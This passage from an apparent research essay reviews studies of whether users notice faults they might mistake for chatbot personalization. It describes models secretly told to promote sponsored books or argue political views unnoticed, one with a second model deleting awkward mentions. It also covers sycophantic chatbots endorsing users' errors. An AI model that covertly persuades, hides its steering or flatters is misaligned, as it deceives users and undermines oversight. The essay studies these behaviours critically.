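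People thus seem most likely to believe sham personalization when the output would suit almost anyone. If the same is true of faults, users should be more likely to mistake extra praise for personalization than to make the same mistake when a system suddenly starts giving them advice about a profession they have never had.

### Controls that do nothing

Many users believe that they shape a feed through its settings, and researchers can test this belief by giving them settings that do not work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts in their feed were, but for some users it randomized the feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. The sham slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

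When posts did not match the setting, participants easily found ways to explain why they fit. Participants also often took responsibility when the feed did not behave as they expected, even when the control was random and their settings had no effect.

Hsu and colleagues repeated the test with 762 people from a representative panel of US adults and found a much smaller effect on satisfaction. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a sham slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. Average satisfaction in any two conditions differed by at most the equivalent of about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Follow-up experiments with 123 people using their own Twitter feeds also found little difference.

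The results may differ partly because the 2018 study showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new ones, so even a sham slider gave people more to read. In the later experiment, participants could get more posts by scrolling. Only 28% of those with the sham slider used it, which also diluted any effect.

Among people who used the sham slider, the estimated chance of a high rating for feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. The estimated effect of the working slider was slightly smaller, though both estimates are uncertain. In a one-minute session, users apparently felt no less in control with a slider that shuffled posts than with one that worked as labeled. The study included no question about whether they thought the slider worked.

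The studies of sham controls and sham personalization show that people can believe a system has adapted to them when it has not, and can keep believing it while using the system. None of these studies introduced a fault to see who would report it, so they do not show whether people would use that belief to explain away harmful output.

### When personalization is the right explanation

Users who blame personalization are sometimes correct. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made several models more agreeable. The student participants in their study sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from these conversations, and had another model judge whether the advice was too agreeable.

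They also added conversations that did not come from any user. These made Llama 4 Scout 15% more likely to give overly agreeable advice and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more likely. Some of the excessive agreement in long conversations may therefore come from having any conversation in the prompt, rather than from what the model can infer about the user. A user could be right that a chatbot agrees with them because they have talked so much, but wrong to think that it has got to know them.

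Political explanations gave clearer evidence of adaptation to the individual. Participants judged that GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred their political views at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. When the model had inferred users' views correctly, its explanations reflected those views more, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. When participants compared explanations written with and without their history, they rated the two differently only about half the time.

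Users can't assume that a model that agrees with them more has adapted to them more, because personalization doesn't always make models more compliant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared personalized and ordinary replies from nine models. The personalized replies generally contained more emotional validation and hedging. But in one of the tasks, eight of the nine models were less likely to accept users' framing of their problems when given personal information about them.

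### What the system has stored, and what it makes up

Personalization can also go wrong because the system's information about the user is inaccurate. Dash and colleagues checked ChatGPT's memory entries against what users had typed. A model acting as judge classified 77% of entries as repeating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as following logically from them, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were probably undeserved, because the judge had no access to files users had uploaded.

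The errors can be ordinary. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored the note "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend. If the chatbot later kept suggesting grunge bands, the user would be right to blame personalization, even though the stored note might be wrong.

Models make up far more about people when they have little information about them. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then had the models complete six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model judged 143,616 resulting claims. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims either relied on stereotypes or had no basis in the three facts.

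In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the rate of unsupported claims ranged from 27% for the more concrete tasks to 59% for the more imaginative ones. Nobody can describe an apartment from someone's job and hobbies without inventing details, so the results don't mean that nearly half of what a chatbot has stored about its users is false. They are more relevant to what happens when someone asks a chatbot to fill in the gaps. Dash and colleagues examined notes from real conversations, which is a better guide to what memory contains.

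Invented details could become a lasting problem if a product saves them. In a pilot, Sun and colleagues had the models update a user profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine of the 12 models kept adding inferred details at a steady rate, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5%. Sun and colleagues used only two fictional users and told the models to preserve earlier details, so the pilot probably exaggerates how persistent such errors would be in practice.

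Asking the chatbot whether it has made something up is of limited help, because models that made more unsupported claims tended to report fewer of them. This pattern is uncertain, since it comes from only 12 models.

Users object to some of these failures. The software workers in *Biased or Personalized?* disliked it when irrelevant personal information carried over from one conversation to another. But an unrelated hobby in a work document is much easier to recognize as a mistake than a plausible false detail or a slightly kinder assessment of someone's work.

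### Adaptation can itself be the fault

In the earlier example, a chatbot praises a business plan that loses money on every sale. Suppose it has stored the note "User responds well to encouragement", which makes it leave out the plan's main weakness. The user who says "it has adapted to me" is then right about the cause, but the advice is still a fault worth reporting. The table separates the question of whether the system adapted from the question of whether its behavior is a fault.

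| Cause of the change | Is "it adapted to me" correct? | Is there a fault to report? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate note leads to a suitable recipe | Yes | No |
| An accurate note leads to flattery instead of honest advice | Yes | Yes |
| A false note leads to unsuitable suggestions | Yes, but to a mistaken idea of the user | Yes |
| An update makes the model flatter everyone, as with GPT-4o in April 2025 | No | Yes |

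Researchers testing the hypothesis will overestimate how often users misidentify the cause of an output if they count every mention of personalization as a mistake. They need to know what produced the output and to ask users separately whether the output is acceptable to them.

Developers may also find it harder to recognize faults in personalization from complaints. If a product handles stored notes badly, one user may get undeserved praise, another a political slant and a third advice about a hobby they don't have. These problems look unrelated, even though they have the same cause. If an update made a model flatter everyone, the complaints would resemble each other.

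Identifying the cause correctly could even make a report less likely. A user who realizes that a stored note is causing the flattery can delete the note instead of reporting the problem. The chatbot's advice to that user may improve, but the developer doesn't learn about a fault that still affects other users.

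## Do people notice when a system is biased or has been tampered with?

People can't report a fault they don't notice, whatever they believe about personalization. To judge how much those beliefs affect reporting, we need to know how often people notice that a system is biased or has been altered. Researchers can measure this by secretly biasing a system, letting people use it, and then asking whether it seemed biased. Because the researchers know what they changed, they can also check whether people who suspect bias have identified the actual bias or are guessing.

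### A chatbot that promotes certain books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a free book from a catalog of about 5,500. The software marked a fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored. It did so at random, so sponsored books were no more likely than others to suit the person choosing. Some participants searched the catalog themselves, while others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. There were five conditions:

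- **Search.** Sponsored books appeared at the top of each page of results, without a label.
- **Neutral chat.** The assistant showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Open persuasion.** The researchers told the model to push the sponsored books hard, without admitting that it was doing so.
- **Labeled persuasion.** The model pushed just as hard, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
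- **Concealed persuasion.** The researchers told the model to promote the sponsored books subtly enough that users would not notice.

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought the system had favored. In the table, accuracy is the average share of these picks that were sponsored. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 20%.

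| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Perceived any bias | Accuracy of those who perceived bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

When the assistant openly tried to persuade them, people chose a sponsored book almost three times as often as when they used the search page, yet fewer than one in four noticed any bias. Those who did could usually say which books the assistant had promoted.

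Salvi and colleagues also calculated a combined detection score, which counts everyone who perceived no bias as having an accuracy of zero. For open persuasion the score is 17.9%, the product of the two rates in the table (0.223 × 0.801). If everyone who perceived bias had named the right books, the score would have risen only to 22.3%. If everyone had perceived bias and been as accurate as that minority, it would have been 80.1%. Detection therefore fails mostly because people don't perceive any bias, and less because they misidentify what the system is promoting. The 80.1% figure is somewhat optimistic, since the people who perceived bias may have been more observant than the rest.

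When the model concealed what it was doing, 14.6% of people perceived bias, a rate statistically indistinguishable from those for search and neutral chat. Concealment made the model less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than in the neutral chat.

About as many people suspected bias under concealed persuasion as with the search page. But those who faced concealed persuasion named the sponsored books correctly about two-thirds of the time, while those who used the search page did barely better than chance. Anyone who only counted complaints would miss this difference.

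Participants' satisfaction also gave them little reason to look for a fault. They were about equally confident in all five conditions that their book was a good fit. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead, 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, so most people who had chosen the book still chose it.

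### Promotion that looks like a good match

The models' tactics help explain why so few people noticed. The researchers classified the sales techniques in the three persuasion conditions and found that, under open persuasion, the model used superlatives and emotional language almost exclusively for sponsored books. But the tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and perfunctory descriptions of them. The researchers did not vary these tactics separately, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. Still, a user can recognize gushing praise from one description but has to compare several to notice that the assistant has undersold the alternatives.

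The model also tied sponsored books to the user's stated tastes more often than it did other books, by 65 percentage points under open persuasion and 33 under concealed persuasion. Someone who has just told an assistant that they love wartime novels will expect it to recommend a book for that reason.

This complicates the finding that people failed to notice, because the researchers asked participants about bias rather than whether they noticed anything odd. A participant might have noticed that the assistant strongly favored one book, wrongly assumed this was because the book suited them, and answered that they saw no bias. The survey cannot separate such people from those who noticed nothing, so the share who noticed something may be higher than 22.3%.

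### Seeing a brand without seeing an advertisement

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, came closer to separating the two steps by asking about brands before asking about advertising. They built a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT and gave it to 179 people for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. For some participants, the software inferred a user profile from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic and worked it into the reply. It did this about eight times in an average conversation. The researchers told participants the study was about the chatbot's personality.

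Between 67% and 88% of the people who received advertisements, depending on the condition, noticed products or brands in the chatbot's replies, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant could not tell because "it was just giving suggestions." Another noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. A third compared the chatbot to a summary of search results, which also feature popular products. Some people mistook the advertising links for references and considered the chatbot more credible because of them.

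These participants saw the output and found an innocent explanation for it. None of their explanations relied on the chatbot adapting to the user, even though the software was using a profile of them. People can dismiss a bias at the attribution step without any belief about personalization, for example because they think chatbots mention whatever is well known.

The people who did recognize the advertising could often compare the chatbot with another one. One said it was fairly obvious "because most LLMs do not do that." Almost all participants had used ChatGPT before, and Tang and colleagues think many detected the advertisements because this chatbot behaved differently. That clue would disappear if the leading chatbots all carried advertising.

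People also objected to advertisements that did not suit the task. One participant asked for help with a cover letter and received a paragraph praising the design tool Canva, which they reported as inappropriate. Another found product links useful in advice on cleaning a bathroom but unwelcome in a cover letter. People reacted similarly to falsely personalized messages that did not fit them.

The experiment may overstate how often people would notice advertising in a commercial chatbot. The software inserted a product whenever it was even remotely relevant, and most of the criticism came only after participants reached the questions about products and advertising. A company could advertise less often and would have no reason to raise the subject.

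### Biased suggestions that seem balanced

A bias toward one side of a political question can be harder to spot than a brand name, because there is no specific word to look for. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others used an autocomplete tool that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The tool ran on the language model GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue for one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people who used the tool were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side as people who wrote without it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that side's opinion.

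A language model can influence people just by producing some views more often than others, and it may do so by accident. The researchers call this "latent persuasion". A campaigner, by contrast, has to compose a message, which readers can examine.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University led a larger study with several of the same researchers, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments, which included 2,582 people in total, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Those whose autocomplete favored the tests ended up almost half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Attitudes shifted even among the about 30% of them who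 accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded each person's opinion weeks earlier, so they could measure how much it changed. Opinions again moved toward the tool's position.

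Few participants seem to have noticed the AI tool's bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those with the tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking.

The three-quarters figure is a rough measure of how many people missed the bias. The phrase "reasonable and balanced", which Jakesch and colleagues had also used, combines two judgments, so someone may agree with it because they found a one-sided argument reasonable. The control group in the first experiment had no tool to rate, so it provides no baseline for how many people would call an even-handed tool balanced.

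The autocomplete format may hide the bias. When one participant in the second experiment began a sentence with "In my view," the tool continued it with an argument that the death penalty should be illegal. To a writer who already opposes the death penalty, the tool seems to have predicted what they were about to say.

In the 2023 study, GPT-3's suggestions tended by default to follow writers who argued strongly for one side. So Jakesch and colleagues inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions on the side the researchers had chosen. As with a politically biased feed, people who disagreed with the tool therefore had a better chance of noticing the bias.

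### Labels and warnings

Telling people about a bias does not always make them notice or resist it. In the labeled condition of the book experiment, participants knew beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books and could see which ones, yet 60% said afterwards that they had perceived no bias or promotional steering. Participants in this condition chose sponsored books slightly less often than those under open persuasion, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also a little less secure because the two groups came from separate experiments a few weeks apart.

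Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the label but did not consider it when judging the chatbot's advice. The label marked a book as sponsored but did not disclose that the chatbot was describing the other books less favorably. Some participants may also have thought that disclosed advertising does not count as bias. The chatbot sometimes even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

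Users can also miss a label. In the advertising experiment, the chatbot showed some participants a "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an advertisement. About half of them did not notice the link, and very few clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop than clicked on the link. One asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a company it had mentioned three times.

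The warnings in the second autocomplete experiment also failed. The researchers told some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither group's attitudes shifted any less than those of people who received no warning. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

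This last result concerns influence rather than noticing. People who received a warning may have recognized the bias and been swayed anyway. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) offers some support for this. In that experiment, 54% of the Democrats and 54% of the Republicans who talked to a politically biased model said it was probably or definitely biased. The model influenced them about as much as it influenced those who did not recognize the bias. Noticing is what matters for reporting, because a person whose opinions have shifted can still send a complaint.

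The 54% is much higher than the 22.3% in the book experiment, perhaps because people expect bias more in political discussions than in book recommendations. But the analysis covered only the people who missed a real bias and left out how many called the neutral model biased. Without that number, we can't tell how many of the 54% detected bias and how many distrust chatbots on politics in general.

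### Eight weeks with a secretly altered assistant

All the experiments so far gave people a system that they had never used before, so they had no memory of its normal behavior. Tampering with a familiar product should be easier to notice, because its users can compare the product with what it was like the week before. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a working assistant with web search, voice input and other common features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

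- **Stealth.** For eight weeks, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's own position on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everybody.
- **Control.** The assistant stayed the same.
- **Single conversation.** The assistant stayed the same for eight weeks. In the final survey, participants then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

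The assistant was secretly instructed to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, briefly, and only where it fitted naturally. When a mention in the last paragraph of a reply was awkward, a second model detected it and the software deleted the paragraph before the user saw it. By contrast, Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025 appeared in unrelated conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

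Many people in the stealth group had no tampering to notice. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation where the assistant mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The assistant mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. The other 40% of people could not have reported the tampering from their own experience.

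The secret arguments had little effect on opinions. They moved the stealth group's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 3% of the typical spread in people's answers, compared with 0.36 standard deviations for the single open conversation.

The effect on how people saw the assistant was larger, though still small. The stealth group agreed more than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 standard deviations, or 0.131 points on the five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.120 standard deviations, or 0.122 points). Strong persuasion was easy to recognize, since people who had the open conversation rated that chatbot 1.55 and 1.28 standard deviations higher on the same two statements than people who had chatted with it about autumn.

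The evidence for the two smaller differences is modest. Velez and colleagues treat these ratings as exploratory. After correction for the number of questions, both p-values were 0.049, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. Since everyone was paid for holding at least ten conversations a week, the number of messages is weak evidence of whether people would have stayed by choice. The stealth group was slightly less willing than the control group to recommend the assistant or keep using it. Ordinary users who mildly disliked an assistant in this way might switch to another product without being able to name a fault.

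### What a group can detect that its members cannot

The tampering was detectable at the group level, meaning that ratings differed between many users of the altered system and many users of the original. Few users could have reported it themselves, because that requires individual detection, in which one user recognizes that something is wrong.

An average difference of 0.131 points is much smaller than one step on the scale. It could arise if 13 in every 100 people answered one step higher than they otherwise would have, for example "neither agree nor disagree" instead of "somewhat disagree", in which case hardly anyone could describe a fault. It could also arise if about 3 in every 100 spotted the persuasion clearly and moved from one end of the scale to the other, in which case those few could write a useful report.

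A single rating would not reveal the tampering in either case. Someone who gives a 3 cannot know that they would have given the unaltered assistant a 2. Ratings also vary widely for reasons unrelated to tampering, with a standard deviation of about one point in the control group. If the ratings follow a bell curve, as assumed for the personalization ratings, a random member of the stealth group would give the assistant a higher persuasiveness rating than a random member of the control group about 54% of the time, barely above chance. For the open conversation, the figure is about 86%.

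Averaging over many people makes the small difference visible because individual variations largely cancel out. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ members, the typical chance error in the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is roughly

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With 1,154 people from the stealth group and 898 from the control group, the chance error is about 0.044, and the observed difference of 0.128 is almost three times as large. With 50 people in each group, the chance error would be 0.2, and a real difference of this size would be indistinguishable from chance. Researchers would need about 960 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual significance threshold.

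This method also requires someone to ask every user the same question, including those with no complaint, and to know who had the altered version. Members of the stealth group didn't have the other participants' ratings or any sign that there were different versions. If someone tampers with a product for all its users at once, there is no unaltered group to compare against, although ratings from before the change could serve the same purpose.

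Participants in the field experiment also knew they were in a study, and the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive information. This may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users. In all of these experiments, researchers also asked people directly about bias or persuasion, and being asked can make someone reconsider a conversation that had seemed normal. Everyday users have to become suspicious on their own, but they have longer to do so and may hear from others who have noticed the same thing.

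## When people notice something odd, do they blame personalization?

Many users don't notice odd behavior at all. When an assistant openly pushed certain books, fewer than one person in four perceived any bias. For those who do notice something, the hypothesis predicts that believing a system adapts to them will make them more likely to blame personalization and less likely to suspect a fault. A worked example shows how large this effect could be for someone who reasons carefully, but the evidence from interviews and forums is more mixed.

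### How a belief in personalization changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone should assign to a cause after seeing new evidence. It needs two numbers for each possible cause. The prior is how probable the person thought the cause was beforehand, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if that cause were at work. For a fault and an odd reply, the rule is

P(fault | odd reply) = P(fault) × P(odd reply | fault) / P(odd reply),

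where P(odd reply) is the sum of prior × likelihood over all the causes.

In this example, a chatbot suddenly praises two people for a business plan that loses money on every sale. One of them, the believer, is fairly sure that the chatbot adapts to its users, while the other, the skeptic, doubts it. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the praise has exactly one cause: personalization, a fault or chance.

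| | Personalization | Fault | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the odd reply | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Believer's prior | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Believer's prior × likelihood | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.0125 |
| **Believer's new probability** | **73%** | **21%** | **6%** |
| Skeptic's prior | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Skeptic's prior × likelihood | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0375 |
| **Skeptic's new probability** | **34%** | **34%** | **32%** |

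The believer and the skeptic both started out thinking a fault was 5% likely, and neither made a mistake in reasoning. The believer just has a better alternative explanation. If both would report a fault once they thought it at least 30% likely, only the skeptic would report this one.

Suppose the chatbot also praises the next bad plan. Personalization and a fault would both probably persist, so more praise has a likelihood of 0.8 under either, but only 0.05 under chance. The believer's probability of a fault rises only from 21% to 22%, while the skeptic's rises from 34% to 49%. Further repetition would never raise the believer's probability much above 22%, because it makes chance less likely but doesn't help distinguish a fault from personalization.

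Other people's experience is far more informative. Suppose instead that strangers report the same oddity on the day of the first odd reply. The probability of this is 0.02 if the cause is personalization, 0.01 if it is chance, and 0.8 if it is a fault affecting everyone. Multiplying these likelihoods by the believer's earlier products gives 0.0028 for personalization, 0.032 for a fault and 0.000125 for chance, which makes a fault about 92% probable. The skeptic reaches 96%, so their different beliefs about personalization now hardly affect their conclusions.

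A believer's idea of what personalization does can matter as much as how firmly they believe in it. Someone who thinks the chatbot only remembers facts, such as the user's line of business, would not expect personalization to produce false praise. If they put the likelihood of such praise under personalization at 0.02 instead of 0.2, they would think a fault 60% probable after a single odd reply, compared with the skeptic's 34%.

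Real users do not do this arithmetic, and their priors are hard to infer from existing studies. Most participants in *Biased or Personalized?* knew that ChatGPT personalizes its answers, but people who know this may still consider personalization an unlikely cause of a particular reply. Some participants also distinguished between memory about a project and memory about themselves. Users who make that distinction have a clearer idea of what personalization can explain.

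### Why gradual drift looks like adaptation

A system that learns from a person's conversations or clicks normally changes gradually, and differently for each person. Gradual drift can therefore look like personalization. If a chatbot becomes slightly warmer every week, users who believe it adapts to them see what they expected, and they have no particular day on which to compare "before" with "after". A sudden change that everyone experiences at once is much harder to explain as personalization, because many unrelated histories would have to produce the same result on the same day.

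The contrast has exceptions. Personalization can change abruptly, for example when a product turns on memory for an account or stores a single misleading note. A fault can also look personal if it affects only some users. A user who asked a colleague about the Claude Code bug that affected only idle sessions might have heard that everything was fine.

According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many users complained after GPT-5's release in August 2025 that the new model had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. The complaints were about lost personalization, but users blamed the new model. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 publicly, so users did not have to work out for themselves that something had changed. We can therefore learn little about silent updates from this episode.

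A smaller study, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), did include unannounced changes. Over several weeks, 22 people chatted with "Day", a companion chatbot the researchers had built. The researchers switched Day's hidden instructions on July 22 and again on August 22. One set instructed Day to dig persistently into a topic, and the other instructed it to get bored and jump between topics. Eighteen participants talked to both versions without knowing about the instructions.

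Participants described the topic-hopping version as spontaneous and said it had "a mind of its own". They attributed the effect of a hidden instruction to the chatbot's character rather than to personalization or a fault. Another participant said Day had matched their energy, which is closer to the explanation the hypothesis predicts.

In the final interviews, the researchers showed participants excerpts from other people's conversations with Day. The excerpts often led participants to ask whether behavior they had taken for personalization was a programmed pattern. They gave participants evidence that their own conversations could not, as the strangers' reports did in the worked example.

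The study is still not a clean test of the hypothesis, because Day did personalize. Before each session, a second model read the participant's entire chat history, updated a profile of them and set goals for the conversation, so participants who thought Day was adapting to them were at least partly right. Yun and colleagues also had no comparison group of people who believed Day treated everyone alike.

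### Students who blamed their own questions

The clearest evidence that people blame themselves for a chatbot's behavior comes from an experiment on sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two programs. Each program trained a model to make predictions, such as whether someone had a high income, and contained four planted errors. The students used a different chatbot for each program, one that endorsed their mistaken ideas and one that corrected them. The researchers designed the chatbots to behave alike when a student's question contained no misconception.

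Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the model's score with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students nevertheless rated both chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the students to describe any differences between the chatbots, without suggesting there were any. Seven described the sycophancy, for instance by saying that one chatbot reinforced their ideas or offered no alternatives. Five noticed other differences, such as tone or formatting. The other 12 said they noticed none.

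Many students who saw a difference blamed their own prompting. One thought they had done worse with the agreeable chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternative ideas because they had not asked open-ended questions. A third said that one chatbot had warned them about mistakes while the other had just validated their ideas, but added that "it could have been the way I prompted". Yet misconceptions were about equally common in students' questions to the two chatbots, and the main difference was in how the chatbots responded to them.

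The first two of these students are not among the 12 whom Bo and colleagues list as having described a difference between the chatbots, so both must have answered that they noticed none. They had seen that the agreeable chatbot was less useful, but they did not count this as a difference because they thought they had caused it. The book experiment left open whether some people who report nothing unusual have noticed something and explained it away, as these two students did.

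This is self-attribution, which is close to the hypothesis but not identical. Like the Facebook users who thought they had scrolled past their friends' posts, a student who says "I asked badly" need not believe that the system has any information about them. Telling users that a chatbot does not adapt to them would correct only the belief in personalization, and someone who blames their prompt would still just rewrite it.

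The students were also partly right, because the agreeable chatbot did respond to what they typed. If they had stated no opinions, it would have had no misconceptions to endorse. But they were wrong to think that a better-behaved chatbot would have endorsed them too.

When the researchers asked about chatbots in everyday life, 12 students described sycophantic chatbots that gave inconsistent answers in order to agree with them. Yet six of those 12 had said they saw no difference between the two chatbots in the experiment. The student who had suspected their own prompting in the experiment blamed the technology in everyday use. They had changed ChatGPT's custom instructions to ask for honesty, and when that did not work, they concluded that chatbots "seem deeply programmed to validate". Repeated failure to fix a problem may teach users that they are not causing it, but a single session with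 an unfamiliar chatbot gives them little chance to learn this.

The students had no history with either chatbot, so they had little reason to think of personalization. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone would have reported the behavior. Still, the experiment shows that people can notice a harmful fault and explain it by something about themselves.

### How users explain flattery and manipulation

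Outside the laboratory, users have more time to become suspicious and more ways to check. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers posts and comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. The researchers searched for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected material from about 54,000 users.

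Some of these users devised their own tests. One proposed weak business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and found that it supported them regardless of merit. Others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or asked ChatGPT again with a different slant to see whether the answer reversed. These tests can reveal flattery, but they don't all help identify its cause. If ChatGPT flatters a user more than a competitor does, the cause could be the model itself or a note about encouragement saved in the user's account, which the competitor has no access to.

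Users also compared versions of ChatGPT from memory. One recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May had become too agreeable. That timing does not match the best-known episode, in which OpenAI released a flattering update in late April and began withdrawing it within days. The user may have had later versions in mind or misremembered the date. A developer could learn from such a post that something seemed to have changed, but would have trouble identifying which update was responsible.

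The explanations that users gave for sycophancy fell into three broad groups:

- **Training.** Human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings produces agreeable models. Other users blamed the text that models learn from.
- **Business motives.** OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people using it and paying for it.
- **Users themselves.** The chatbot mirrors whoever is talking to it, or everyone's demand for approval has shaped how it treats all users.

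Only the third group comes close to the hypothesis, and it includes two quite different ideas. One is that the chatbot mirrors the individual user, whose own behavior would then explain the flattery. The other is that millions of users have collectively taught it to flatter, in which case the behavior affects everybody and someone who objects has a reason to complain.

One user attributed GPT-4o's flattery to both personalization and a business motive. They cited what they said were OpenAI's instructions telling the model to adapt to each user's tone and preferences, and they blamed OpenAI for requiring this. People can believe that a system adapts to its users and still find its behavior unacceptable.

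Many users dealt with the flattery on their own, whatever they blamed for it. They wrote custom instructions, skipped the compliments, moved to another chatbot or stopped using AI for personal conversations. OpenAI doesn't learn about the problem from any of these responses, although it can read a public forum. Some users also liked the behavior, especially those who were lonely or in distress. By the researchers' rough count, about 10% of the discussions included positive feelings about it, slightly more than included serious concerns.

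The forum posts can't show how often people explain flattery as personalization. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts about sycophancy, so they found people who had already recognized it. Someone who thought ChatGPT had got to know them would be unlikely to complain in a post that it was too agreeable.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) included people who had not complained. Thirty-four adults under 30 saw 11 scenarios, each with two replies to the same request. One reply was neutral, and the other contained a manipulative element such as flattery or unrequested product recommendations. The researchers asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one participants recognized the product recommendations as manipulative, but only 17 recognized the flattery.

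Participants who missed the manipulation often considered it ordinary behavior. They took flattery for politeness and a padded answer for thoroughness, or said this was probably just how the model worked. Some doubted their own judgment. When a chatbot overestimated the user's intelligence, one participant said they would assume it was right and that they were in the top 1–2%. As with the chatbot that promoted brands, none of these explanations relies on a belief in personalization.

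One scenario did contain visible personalization, with the assistant using details from earlier in the conversation to draw conclusions about the user. Several participants said that it had crossed a line, and one said that it violated their privacy by knowing too much. They correctly recognized the behavior as personalized and objected to it for that reason. Users are more likely to overlook a fault when personalization seems to explain something pleasant than when it shows them how much the system has inferred about them.

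Shi and colleagues also asked who was responsible. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot gave references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. People who blame the company have somebody to complain to, but those who consider invented references inherent to language models may see no point in reporting them.

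In the flattery scenario, six participants held the user responsible, but that doesn't mean they thought the user caused the flattery. One explained that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot, which criticizes users for believing the flattery. We therefore can't count these answers as self-attribution. The participants were also judging short invented exchanges, so they had no history with the assistant that could have explained its behavior.

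### Companion users who blame the company

People who treat a chatbot as a partner or close friend often blame the company as soon as the chatbot changes, even though many have spent months shaping its character and recording their shared history. This suggests that believing in personalization is not enough to hide faults, since these users should otherwise be among the last to recognize them.

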